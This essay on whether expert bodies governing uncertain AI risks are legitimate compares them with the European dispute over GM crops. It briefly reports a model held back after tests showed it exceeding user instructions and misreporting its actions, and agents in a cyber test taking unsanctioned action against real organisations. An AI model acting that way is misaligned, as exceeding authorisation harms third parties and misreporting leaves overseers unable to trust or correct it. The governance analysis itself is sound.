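# Public legitimacy of expert-led governance of uncertain AI risks

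## What legitimacy means when experts govern an uncertain risk

In expert-led governance, specialists assess a risk and have strong or final influence over what other people may do about it. Medicines agencies, nuclear inspectorates and food safety authorities all work roughly this way. Since 2023, governments have been building expert bodies for frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. These bodies may have to ask for restraint on something many people want, often without being able to quantify the danger that would justify it. The problem of legitimacy is whether people accept these bodies' right to ask, and whether they ought to.

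OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, illustrates most of the difficulty of having experts govern an uncertain risk. The company delayed the model because its own researchers had raised security concerns, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). In tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Nobody outside the company could tell how much harm it would have done. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist in London, supported the delay but pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information did not show how likely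 the model was to cause harm.

OpenAI restrained itself in that case, but suppose a public body had seen the same test results and ordered the company to keep the model off the market against its wishes. Customers would lose a product, the company would lose revenue, and the officials would be unable to state the odds of the harm they were trying to prevent. What would entitle them to give that order, and why would anyone accept it?

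### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, uses "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it can mean any danger. The IAI's *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty* gives a plain version of his distinction between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the likelihoods. Under ignorance, their list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and they do not know what is missing.

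Only risk in this narrow sense can be calculated. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad release would do £10 billion of damage and a delay would cost £50 million. The expected loss from releasing is the probability of that damage, *p*, multiplied by £10 billion, so delay is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1 in 200. An insurer with decades of records on house fires can estimate *p*, and anyone can check the calculation. Even then, the calculation doesn't settle who should bear the loss or whether a small chance of catastrophe deserves extra weight. Now suppose that one competent evaluator puts *p* at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 20, and that no agreed method shows either to be wrong. The expected loss is £1 million on the low estimate, which favours release, and £500 million on the high one, which favours delay. The formula still works, but the decision depends entirely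 on which estimate is used.

That choice is open to abuse because interested parties have strong incentives to pick whichever assumptions produce the number they want. This point is central to *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, an essay from the STEPS Centre, a British research centre. Honest experts feel pressure in the same direction. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling argued that even experts who admit uncertainty tend to reduce it to something measurable, which lets policymakers present a contestable decision as "science-based". He wanted experts to resist the pressure to simplify and policymakers to answer for their decisions.

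The decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have involved uncertainty and some ignorance too. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Baronchelli added that the behaviour of many interacting AI agents cannot always be predicted by testing each one alone. He also compared the delay to a carmaker's refusal to sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. Engineers can count brake failures and know what happens when brakes fail, so the comparison leaves out the hard part of the decision and makes the delay look obvious.

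Larger questions about AI are even less like the risks in an insurer's tables. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), qualified the warning with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, as Burnham read it to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They thought this could happen through AI doing more and more of the research that produces the next AI. How far and how fast that will go is uncertain, and progress could slow down as well as speed up, according to AISI's *Technical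 primer* on the subject. An *uncertain risk*, then, is a possible harm whose probability, size or mechanism nobody can estimate with agreed methods.

Precaution means restricting an activity before there is conclusive evidence that it causes harm. OpenAI's delay was precautionary, and Europeans fought for three decades over precaution with genetically modified crops. Any rule for acting on incomplete evidence will sometimes restrict harmless activities and sometimes allow harmful ones. A precautionary rule accepts more needless restrictions in order to allow less harm. It also has a political weakness. If a body blocks a model and nothing bad happens, its supporters will credit the block and its critics will conclude that there was never any danger. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody released the model.

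### Legitimacy as a fact and as a norm

Calculation will not settle such a decision, so somebody must have the authority to make it. Legitimacy has two meanings, and people often switch between them. A body is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept that it has the right to decide, and in the prescriptive sense if it actually has that right. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the concept as having both senses and keeps them apart for clarity.

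His example of the prescriptive kind is German constitutional law, which sets unusually exact conditions. The state may interfere with someone's freedom or property only if a statute explicitly allows it, and the official who does so must be appointed through a chain that leads back through government and parliament to the voters. Private bodies may sometimes exercise public powers, but each exception needs an explicit justification, and superior expertise can be one. On that view, a legislature may accept a body's superior knowledge of AI models as a reason to give it the power to block one, but the knowledge does not by itself confer that power.

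A body can be legitimate in one sense and not in the other. A regulator may have a faultless statute behind it while half the country regards its rulings as a fraud, and a charlatan may be popular without deserving any authority. Surveys can measure only whether people regard a body as legitimate, and *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026), a review of survey research, uses the word in that sense. A poll showing that most people trust or distrust a regulator therefore doesn't settle whether it deserves its powers.

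The political scientist Fritz Scharpf adds that legitimacy is relational. A decision that affects people's vital interests or deep convictions needs a much stronger justification to keep them from evading or resisting it. A body with enough legitimacy to issue technical guidance may have far too little to take away a tool on which people have built their businesses.

### Input, output and throughput

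Scharpf also gave the most widely used account of where acceptance comes from. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part, usually through elections, and from those in power responding to them. Burnham appealed to it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Output legitimacy comes from results. Defenders of the European Union have long answered the charge that voters are too remote from Brussels by arguing that the common market works, and that this is a reason to accept the institutions that built it. An AI regulator would earn output legitimacy if, for example, it found a flaw that let a model break into hospital systems and had the developer fix it before release.

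Vivien Schmidt (2010) added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process that turns demands into policy. Schmidt and Wood's *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) gives its criteria as accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. American oversight of AI offers an example where it is lacking. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even if the tests are excellent, outsiders cannot tell whether officials hold two rival companies to the same standard.

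Scholars often assume that input and output legitimacy can substitute for each other, so that good results excuse a lack of participation, and a policy that citizens have approved survives poor results. Schmidt and Wood explain that throughput legitimacy works differently. A fair and open procedure cannot make up for bad results or the absence of a public voice, but a bad procedure can discredit both good results and public participation. They still call throughput indispensable, particularly where voters are far removed from the administrative process or where a policy's results are indeterminate in the short term. Both conditions hold for a body that blocks AI models on uncertain evidence. It cannot point to the disasters it has averted, so it has to rely more on procedure and on its mandate than an air safety regulator with decades of falling accident rates does.

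Engel reports a laboratory experiment that casts some doubt on whether people value having a say for its own sake. Participants earned money through a tedious task and then owed 30% of it as a tax, which went to one of ten listed organisations. They could pay to have the recipient chosen by a system that gave their votes some weight, instead of at random. The more influence a system gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable, and Engel and his co-authors concluded that participants were buying influence to get the result they wanted. The participants were mostly students and the stakes were small donations, so the finding will not transfer directly to AI. It still suggests that people who demand a public voice, and feel sure of what the public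 will say, may mainly want that outcome.

### Trust in competence and trust in motives

Few citizens can check a model evaluation or trace how their vote affects a regulator's ruling. Engel argues that in practice, legitimacy in the descriptive sense is a matter of belief, and essentially of trust, which is easy to destroy and hard to build.

Trusting an expert body means believing both that its members are competent to get the answer right and that their motive is to serve the public, rather than themselves or somebody else. In September 2026, OpenAI's researchers had the public's trust in their competence but did not fully have its trust in their motives. None of the scientists quoted above suggested that the company's staff had misread their own tests. Barez called the delay "great news" but also asked for independent oversight, because such choices should not depend only on a company's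 voluntary process. The reverse can also happen, since people might trust the motives of honest volunteers with nothing to gain but not their competence to oversee a reactor.

The distinction between doubting a body's competence and doubting its motives matters because the remedies differ. A body that people think incompetent can hire better scientists and publish its successes, but if people think it self-interested, greater competence may only make it look more dangerous. The usual fear about motives is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rule or regulator meant to restrain it. Barez also raised this fear, wondering how outside evaluators could assess AI systems "without these companies just capturing regulation for their benefit". A regulator that recruits from the industry to gain competence may make people trust its motives less.

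### Consent that lasts

*Durable consent* is acceptance of a body's authority that outlasts an unwelcome decision, an error or a change of government, and each of these tests something different. A body's popularity in ordinary times is weak evidence of legitimacy, because people easily accept an authority that has never got in their way.

An unwelcome decision distinguishes people who accept a body's authority from those who have only agreed with its decisions so far. Obedience alone is weak evidence of acceptance, because people can comply while objecting. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the US administration, at the administration's request, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In the same announcement, the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term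 default".

People can judge an expert body's competence partly by its errors, and its motives partly by how it handles them. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026, AI agents in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this a week after discovering it. Engel notes that transparency gives people more to judge by but also makes occasional mistakes widely known, so a candid body may look worse than a secretive one that errs more often.

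A change of government shows whether acceptance of an expert body depended on the party that set it up. A Conservative government set up AISI in November 2023, and three years later a Labour prime minister was quoting its letter to Parliament. That is a good sign for AISI's standing among politicians, but it is not evidence of what the public thinks. AISI does not make binding decisions, so most people have never had to live with one.

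### Who assesses frontier AI, and who should decide

Several kinds of organization now assess the risks. AI companies have internal safety teams, like the one whose concerns stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Private independent evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, test models or check companies' safety claims. Governments have their own institutes. AISI has counterparts in 10 other countries, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Some government departments can compel companies to act. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model for two weeks.

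Expert bodies often lack power, and British MPs have asked who should hold it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee wants those gaps closed, but it wants a government that answers to Parliament, informed by researchers, to decide which risks society should accept.

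Others would draw the line elsewhere. One camp would leave much more to independent experts, on the ground that politicians and voters lack the knowledge and patience to deal with dangers that have not yet happened. Another distrusts the warnings themselves, arguing that those who warn of an unmeasurable danger would often gain money or authority from controlling it. A third would involve citizens, for instance through a mini-public, a group usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, which studies an issue and makes recommendations. However, Lünich and Starke find that superficial public involvement risks a backlash.

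Three disagreements underlie the camps' positions. The first is about what kind of decision remains when the data can't settle how to handle a risk. If it is mainly a matter of informed judgement, experts should do it better than anyone else, but if it is a choice about whose losses count and how much danger is tolerable, their training gives them no special claim to make it. The second is about whether any institution can make experts' motives visible enough for strangers to rely on them. The third is about whether deliberation among a few hundred citizens can win the acceptance of the millions who didn't take part.

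## The European dispute over genetically modified crops, 1990 to 2026

European governments began regulating genetically modified (GM) crops before anyone was selling them in Europe. In April 1990 they adopted two directives, one for modified micro-organisms inside laboratories and factories and one for organisms released into the environment. Nobody had shown that a modified plant had harmed anyone, but in the preamble to the second directive, *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), the Council of the European Communities justified regulation on the grounds that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of releasing them "may be irreversible". Officials also hoped that visible early regulation would reassure a public already uneasy about genetic engineering and spare a young industry from conflict.

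Under the release directive, a company first applied to one country's authority for a field trial, with a dossier on the organism, the site and its emergency plans. If the trial raised no alarm, the company could apply to sell the product. The authority then had 90 days to refuse the application or forward it with its support to the European Commission, the executive body in Brussels, and other countries had 60 days to object. If the countries couldn't settle an objection, the Commission decided through a committee of national officials. Approval applied in every member state. A government could not ban an approved product on grounds the procedure had covered, although a safeguard clause allowed temporary bans in case of risk. Governments could consult the public about field trials if they thought it appropriate, but citizens had no part in the decision to put a product on sale.

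In Europe, the use of genetic engineering triggered regulatory scrutiny, whatever the plant was for, whereas American regulators mostly looked at the finished product. Mohorčich (2018) argues in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* that the European approach made a slow-ripening tomato and a weevil-resistant cotton equally suspect.

The directive obliged governments to prevent "adverse effects" but did not specify what those were. Levidow and Carr (2000), in *Biotechnology Risk Regulation in Europe*, trace much of the later conflict to disagreement on that point. In 1994 a company applied to sell oilseed rape that tolerated the weedkiller glufosinate. The crop might pass this tolerance to its wild relatives, creating weeds that glufosinate could not kill. Denmark, which was trying to keep farm chemicals out of its drinking water, wanted the assessment to cover the overall effect on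 weedkiller use. Britain and France, which were handling the application, answered that resistant weeds were "an agricultural problem" and that farmers could use something else.

The same argument arose over maize engineered to produce Bt, an insect-killing toxin that organic farmers had sprayed for decades. Constant exposure to Bt could breed resistant insects, which would make the organic farmers' sprays ineffective. France accepted the manufacturer's reply that other ways of controlling insects would remain. Both sides could accept that resistance might appear, but they disagreed about whether it mattered, and field trials could not settle that question.

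### From the first shipments to the moratorium

In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, might have passed from cattle to humans. Two weeks later the European Commission authorised imports of soya that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The first shipments arrived in November, and Greenpeace began a Europe-wide campaign against them, according to the chronology in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001). The same kinds of official who had vouched for beef were now vouching for the soya, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering.

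British shoppers had willingly bought some GM food. Two supermarket chains were selling a tomato paste labelled as made from genetically altered tomatoes, and in the summer of 1996 it outsold its competitors, as Mohorčich recounts. The GM soya was unlabelled and mixed with conventional soya, so nobody could choose it or avoid it. The paste was also cheap and went on sale before most of the bad publicity, so its success doesn't prove that labels would have made the soya acceptable. But it is evidence against the idea that Europeans rejected the technology from the start.

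At a ministers' meeting in June 1996, France was the only one of the fifteen member states prepared to vote for approving a Bt maize called Bt176. The Commission could still approve it that December because, under the directive's committee rules, it adopted its own proposal whenever ministers failed to act on it within three months. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned the maize within weeks under the safeguard clause. Italy soon lifted its ban, but Levidow and Carr found that few governments supported the Commission's demand that Austria and Luxembourg lift theirs.

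Opposition then rose quickly, though not everywhere. Between 1996 and 1999 the share of people opposed to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, but only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands. Campaigners used the approval procedure by supplying sympathetic authorities, such as those of Austria and Denmark, with scientific papers and experts. The authorities then raised objections or asked for more data. An activist whom Mohorčich quotes recalled that the companies' applications "were really quite sketchy, so it was easy to critique them".

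The Commission approved no GM product after April 1998. By then the 1990 directive had allowed 18 onto the market, according to *Division of powers between the EU and the Member States*. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new authorisations. No law imposed this moratorium. The five held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national ministers meet, and 26 were enough to block a decision. If ministers blocked an approval, the matter returned to the Commission, which could have approved products alone, as it had with Bt176, but chose not to.

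Supermarkets began rejecting GM ingredients at about the same time. The British chain Iceland Foods dropped them from its own-brand goods, and nearly every large European retailer followed. Marris and colleagues report that by July 1999, after many calls from customers, three big British supermarkets had removed all products containing GM ingredients. Mohorčich, drawing on the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, explains why this mattered more than an ordinary boycott. European supermarkets were few, competed fiercely on quality and could buy non-GM supplies elsewhere, so their refusal put pressure on food processors and, through them, on farmers on other continents.

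Levidow and Carr argued that shoppers used boycotts to "vote" because no democratic procedure was open to them. But boycotts were an unusual kind of vote, because shops responded to the people who telephoned and to one another, and they also withdrew the products from people who would have bought them.

### Rebuilding the system

Meanwhile, governments had begun to concede the argument about harm. In 1998 the British environment ministry reinterpreted the directive to include the effects of farming practices, then paid for farm-scale trials of how the weedkillers used with GM crops affected wildlife. Environmental groups sat on the steering committee. Britain also set up a new advisory commission on farm biotechnology and, in 2003, held a national debate called "GM Nation?"

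In 2001 a new EU directive replaced the 1990 one. It set time limits on approvals and required monitoring after sale and public consultation on releases. In January 2002 the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), largely in response to BSE. EFSA's scientists would assess risks and publish their opinions, while the Commission and national governments would decide how to manage the risks. This division was meant to keep trade interests out of the science and make politicians answer for the policy. Laws passed in 2003 gave EFSA the central role in assessing GM food and feed, and required producers to label these products and trace them through the supply chain.

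These reforms addressed most of the complaints critics had made in 1996. They improved the process and gave consumers a choice, but they gave no one a way to refuse a crop that EFSA considered safe and people disliked for other reasons.

### The exporters' suspicion

Many Europeans suspected that experts were reassuring them on behalf of an industry. "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry", a woman in north London said in 1996. American farmers and biotechnology companies suspected that European governments were using imaginary dangers to keep out foreign competition.

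In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina took this complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health lets each country choose its level of protection, but a restriction must rest on a risk assessment and must not be a disguised barrier to trade. The three countries pointed out that the EU's own scientific committees had given favourable opinions on several of the products it was delaying.

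A WTO panel ruled mostly for the complainants in 2006. It found that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedure, and that the bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or find that Europe had been protecting its farmers from competition. The EU did not appeal, and later settled with Canada and Argentina.

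The charge of protectionism had some truth to it, but it does not explain the whole dispute. Austria subsidised organic farming heavily and regarded GM crops as a threat to it, and the Italian parliament worried about competition with traditional varieties. But European firms, including Zeneca and the Swiss company Novartis, also lost their home market, and the bans began with environment ministries and public protest rather than a lobby of maize growers. A country can pass the same ban out of honest fear or for commercial reasons. A trade panel that asks for a risk assessment does not have to guess the motive, but it also dismisses any objection that is not about measurable harm.

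### Deadlock and the national opt-out

Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a sweet maize for import. Ministers had failed to agree on it, so the Commission decided alone, and this became the normal way of approving GM products.

Under the rules that followed, EFSA gives an opinion, the Commission drafts a decision, and national representatives vote on the draft. If they cannot decide, they vote again in an appeal committee. Approving or rejecting the draft requires a *qualified majority*, which since 2014 has meant 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population. For example, 15 of today's 27 governments might vote against an import while eight vote for it and four abstain. If the 15 represent half the EU's population, they meet the threshold for member states but not the one for population, so the draft is neither approved nor rejected and the Commission must decide. When EFSA's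 opinion has been favourable, the Commission has almost always approved the import.

This arrangement suited governments better than it suited the Commission. A minister could abstain or vote no, tell voters so at home, and rely on the Commission to let in the animal feed that the country's farmers needed. When Jean-Claude Juncker became Commission president in 2014, he complained that the law forced the Commission to authorise products even when a clear majority of member states opposed them. The European Parliament has passed dozens of non-binding objections to such approvals. Unelected officials thus approved products on expert advice, while elected politicians in national governments avoided responsibility for the decisions.

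Growing the crops was even harder. The Commission approved Amflora, a starch potato, in 2010, but its manufacturer withdrew it. In 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not resubmitted its revised drafts to the national committees. One Bt maize remained legal to plant, and Spain grew most of it. Governments that wanted to ban it had to present their objections as new scientific evidence of risk, and EFSA generally rejected that evidence.

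Under the opt-out directive of 2015, a member state no longer has to dispute EFSA's science to refuse cultivation. It can cite grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects. By October 2015, 17 countries and four regions had opted out for all or part of their territory. The European Parliament rejected a parallel proposal to let countries refuse imports of GM food and feed, partly because it would have broken up the single market, so votes on imports continued to deadlock. The opt-out worked for cultivation, which could differ from country to country, but did not change shared decisions such as those on imports.

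### The regulation of 2026

By then breeders had a newer tool, gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the existing GMO law. The Commission concluded in a 2021 study that this law did not suit these plants, and in 2023 it proposed a separate one.

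The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, as judged by limits on the size and number of their genetic changes. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, gives the maximum as 40 changes in soya and 120 in wheat. An authority checks that a plant meets these equivalence criteria but does not assess its safety, and a plant that passes is exempt from GMO law. Seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties, but food from them needs no label. All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2. They still need risk assessment, authorisation and a label on the final product, and countries may still ban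 their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, though unavoidable traces of category 1 plants do not break the organic rules.

Category 1 excludes plants engineered to tolerate a herbicide, because careless use may breed resistant weeds or increase spraying. It also excludes plants engineered to produce a known insecticide, because they may harm pollinators. Both exclusions go back to disputes in the 1990s, when Denmark and Austria raised objections of this kind and Britain and France said such risks were someone else's responsibility.

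Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against the text in the Council on 21 April 2026, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the EU, 2026). All five countries that had declared the 1999 moratorium were among the 18 in favour. Parliament approved the text on 17 June. In 2024, before the last European elections, it had wanted consumer labels and a ban on patenting the plants. Members tried to restore those demands, but an amendment at this stage needed 361 votes, a majority of all 720 members, and only 663 were present. Some of the amendments failed narrowly, according to Meunier. The new rules apply from 17 July 2028 under the European Commission's timetable.

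Supporters argue that farmers need hardier crops soon and that a plant nobody can tell from a conventional one poses no special danger. Jessica Polfjärd, who negotiated for Parliament, called the techniques "safe, science-based breeding technologies" in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. The regulation's preamble adds that laboratories often cannot detect the changes, which makes the old law hard to enforce. This is a good argument against relying on laboratory tests but a weaker one against labels, since organic labels depend on paperwork and the seed rules already create some of the records needed.

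Most of the opponents repeatedly raise labelling. The Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia not in favour of the agreement on the proposal* (2025) objected to a deal under which category 1 products would reach shops unlabelled. The consumer group SAFE (2026) says that the loss of labelling and traceability erodes consumers' rights and threatens organic certification. In Parliament, critics also warned that patents would give a few companies control of seeds, and the Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments had argued that the matter belonged to national governments, as the Council of the EU's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) notes.

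In September 2026 Slovakia sued the Parliament and the Council, and a German organic plant-breeding association and others brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Prime Minister Robert Fico complained that the regulation amounted to telling people, without any evidence, that everything was fine. He added, according to TASR's *PM Fico*, that "we don't know what it could do to people", which is nearly what the north London woman had said thirty years earlier.

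According to SAFE, the Slovak case relies on the 2018 ruling that these plants are GMOs. That argument looks weak on its own, because the judges were interpreting a law that Parliament and the Council are free to change, and the new regulation still classifies the plants as GMOs while exempting some of them. Slovakia would have a stronger case if it showed a breach of higher law, such as the precautionary principle in the EU treaties.

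The Slovak public also cannot simply follow the scientists, because scientists disagree. The Slovak Academy of Sciences supports the regulation, but some of its members signed an appeal against it. ENSSER, a network of critical scientists, disputes the academy's position in *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation*. England deregulated gene-edited plants earlier, and there is also a court case over labels there. Bosse (2026) reports in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation* that a minister decided against requiring labels after officials wrongly advised him that he could require them only for seeds.

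### How far the case resembles AI

Most warnings about GM crops in the 1990s came from outside the industry: environmental groups, organic farmers, cautious governments and a few official advisers on wildlife. Companies and most regulators reassured the public. Experts had been more cautious in 1975, when about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors met at Asilomar in California to draw up voluntary limits on genetic experiments, but they were confident by the time there were products to sell.

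Many of the people who build AI are still warning about it while they sell it. OpenAI's own researchers stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and a government institute warned the British prime minister about losing control. In 1999 a sceptical European could ask who profited from assurances that genetically modified soya was safe. A sceptic about AI can ask who profits from the warnings as well as the reassurances. The European history shows how badly unexplained reassurance can fail, but it is much less informative about how people respond when experts ask them to be afraid.

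GM crops also differ from AI in who benefits. Monsanto, its competitors and some farmers stood to gain from GM crops, but shoppers saw food that was no tastier and hardly cheaper, so they noticed almost no loss when they refused it. Exporters, who had no vote in Europe, bore much of the cost. People who use an AI model every day, however, will notice when an authority takes it away. Public support for precaution over GM food is poor evidence that the public would support precaution over AI, because Europeans were mostly giving up something they had never wanted.

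Shoppers could also refuse genetically modified food, at least once there were labels and supermarkets willing to act. Someone who dislikes AI can avoid chatbots but can't easily avoid the software an employer or bank uses, and abstaining gives no protection if somebody else uses a model to attack a hospital. In that respect AI is more like pollen from modified crops than modified tomato paste, which shoppers could choose not to buy. Large business customers might do something like what the supermarkets did by refusing to buy models that no outsider has tested. They would have to care about outside testing as much as Iceland Foods cared about its customers, and they would need other suppliers.

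Farmers took up GM crops quickly by the standards of agriculture. The area planted worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, by the figures Mohorčich cites. But each crop still needed a growing season, and Europe could stop approving products for six years and rewrite its laws while the crops awaiting approval stayed much the same. The gene-editing rules will apply ten years after the court ruling that prompted them. AI developers replace their models within months, so a six-year pause would outlast many generations of models, and a rule drafted for one model would take effect when a different one was in use. The 1990 principle of widening a release only after evaluating the previous step could still work for AI, provided the evaluators can keep up.

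The problem of defining harm is the part of the crop dispute that applies best to AI. In the 1990s no British regulator had clear responsibility for the weedkillers that farmers would spray on herbicide-tolerant crops, so assessors could find a crop safe without considering what worried many people. An AI institute is open to the same complaint if it tests for cyberattacks and loss of control but treats lost jobs or the power of a few companies as another department's responsibility. A narrow remit may be right, since nobody can test a model for everything, but then some other body has to be visibly responsible for the rest.

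The voting deadlock is a warning for the design of any expert body that reports to politicians. If ministers can abstain and leave officials to approve or block a model, the officials will get the blame for a choice that was never purely technical. Europe's 2015 remedy has a narrower use. It could let countries make different choices because a maize field stays in one place, although its pollen can spread. A country could similarly keep AI out of its schools or courts whatever its neighbours did, but it could not opt out of a dangerous model that a company in another country had already released.

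## The case for leaving risk decisions to independent experts

European ministers abstained on GM imports and left the Commission to approve them, which gave officials a power that no politician wanted to admit giving. Defenders of independent expertise would delegate such decisions openly. Legislators would decide which harms the law should prevent, and specialists whom ministers cannot easily dismiss would decide what that requires in each case.

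One argument for leaving risk decisions to independent experts is that specialists know more. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Majone (1998) put more weight on the trouble elected governments have making promises that anyone believes, which expert advice can't fix. He thought expertise could not by itself explain why governments create independent regulators, since politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire expert advisers whenever they want.

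Politicians gain little from a policy that pays off after the next election, and their successors can drop it. Majone's clearest example is public utilities. Once a water company has laid its pipes, it can't take them elsewhere, so politicians can win votes by holding prices below the long-run cost. Companies that foresee this will not build enough. Nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some historians think the aim was to stop city governments from exploiting the companies and deterring investment. Regulators who did not have to win the next election could make a more believable promise not to do this.

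An independent regulator is useful mainly when enforcing a safety rule would be unpopular. Suppose a government promises to block any AI model that fails a certain safety test. The promise is easy to keep until a popular model fails six weeks before an election. Developers who expect ministers to give way have little reason to spend money on passing, and careful developers will fall behind careless ones.

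### Public fear as a guide to risk

Stephen Breyer, an American judge, also distrusted the public's sense of which dangers matter. His *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, published in 1993, the year before he joined the Supreme Court, describes many regulations whose costs bear little relation to the harm they prevent. A review of the same title (Zubler, 1994) repeats some of his figures. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. At a waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million was spent to make the soil clean enough for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, although no children were eating it.

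Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which the public misjudges risks, Congress responds with strict but haphazard laws, and the guesswork in the science makes the resulting rules look arbitrary, which alarms the public further. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers compared the public's worries with those of experts. The public put industrial pollution of waterways near the top and cared little about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The experts ranked radon above water pollution. Breyer saw little hope of teaching people to think differently about small risks. He wanted a small, prestigious group of civil servants, with experience in several agencies and protection from political pressure, to set priorities across the government.

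The psychological part of this case comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Laws of Fear* (2005) describes *probability neglect*, the habit of focusing on the worst case and ignoring how likely it is. People also judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, which is why air travel worries them more than heat waves do (Sunstein, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003).

Sunstein criticized the precautionary principle because regulation can do harm too. Breyer gave the example of sewage disposal rules that would have saved one life every five years but caused two extra cancer deaths every year, or ten for each life saved, because they encouraged people to burn the waste. Sunstein argued that the principle, taken literally, forbids both the rule and the failure to make it, and that it seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk and ignore the others.

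In his account, a well-run democracy calms baseless fears but also acts against serious dangers that the public isn't worried about, so his theory is not simply a case for less regulation. People who warn about AI would like governments to take up the second of these duties.

Breyer and Sunstein are most persuasive where somebody knows the odds. A traveller who overrates the danger of flying makes a mistake that accident statistics can correct. Uncertain risks have no such statistics, so a citizen who dwells on the worst case isn't ignoring a number that the experts have. Sunstein allows for this with his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which applies to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Reviewers doubted other parts of the case. Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, raised questions about quantitative risk assessment, the supposedly scientific part of the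 work, and Zubler cited evidence that workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately.

### How delegation is supposed to stay democratic

Joseph Biden, then a senator, called Stephen Breyer "presumptuous and elitist" at Breyer's confirmation hearings in 1994. Breyer had already answered this criticism in his book, where he argued that if one group sets priorities by published criteria, Congress and the voters face a few clear choices instead of many obscure ones and know whom to hold responsible. He had a point, since it is hard to imagine voters knowingly choosing to spend $4.2 billion to avert one death.

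Under this arrangement, a legislature might forbid the release of any AI model that gives an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. A specialist agency would work out which tests would reveal such help, take comments on them, run them on each new model and block the release of those that fail. Elected politicians would appoint the agency's members for fixed terms and could not dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling, but they would control the agency's budget and could amend the law.

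Majone thought that the simplest and most effective control on an agency was a duty to give reasons. Critics can challenge published reasons, and courts can review them. Judges can check whether the agency kept to its statute and explained its decision without knowing how to test a model. British regulators, by contrast, had an incentive to say as little as possible, because a court could hardly review reasons that nobody had stated.

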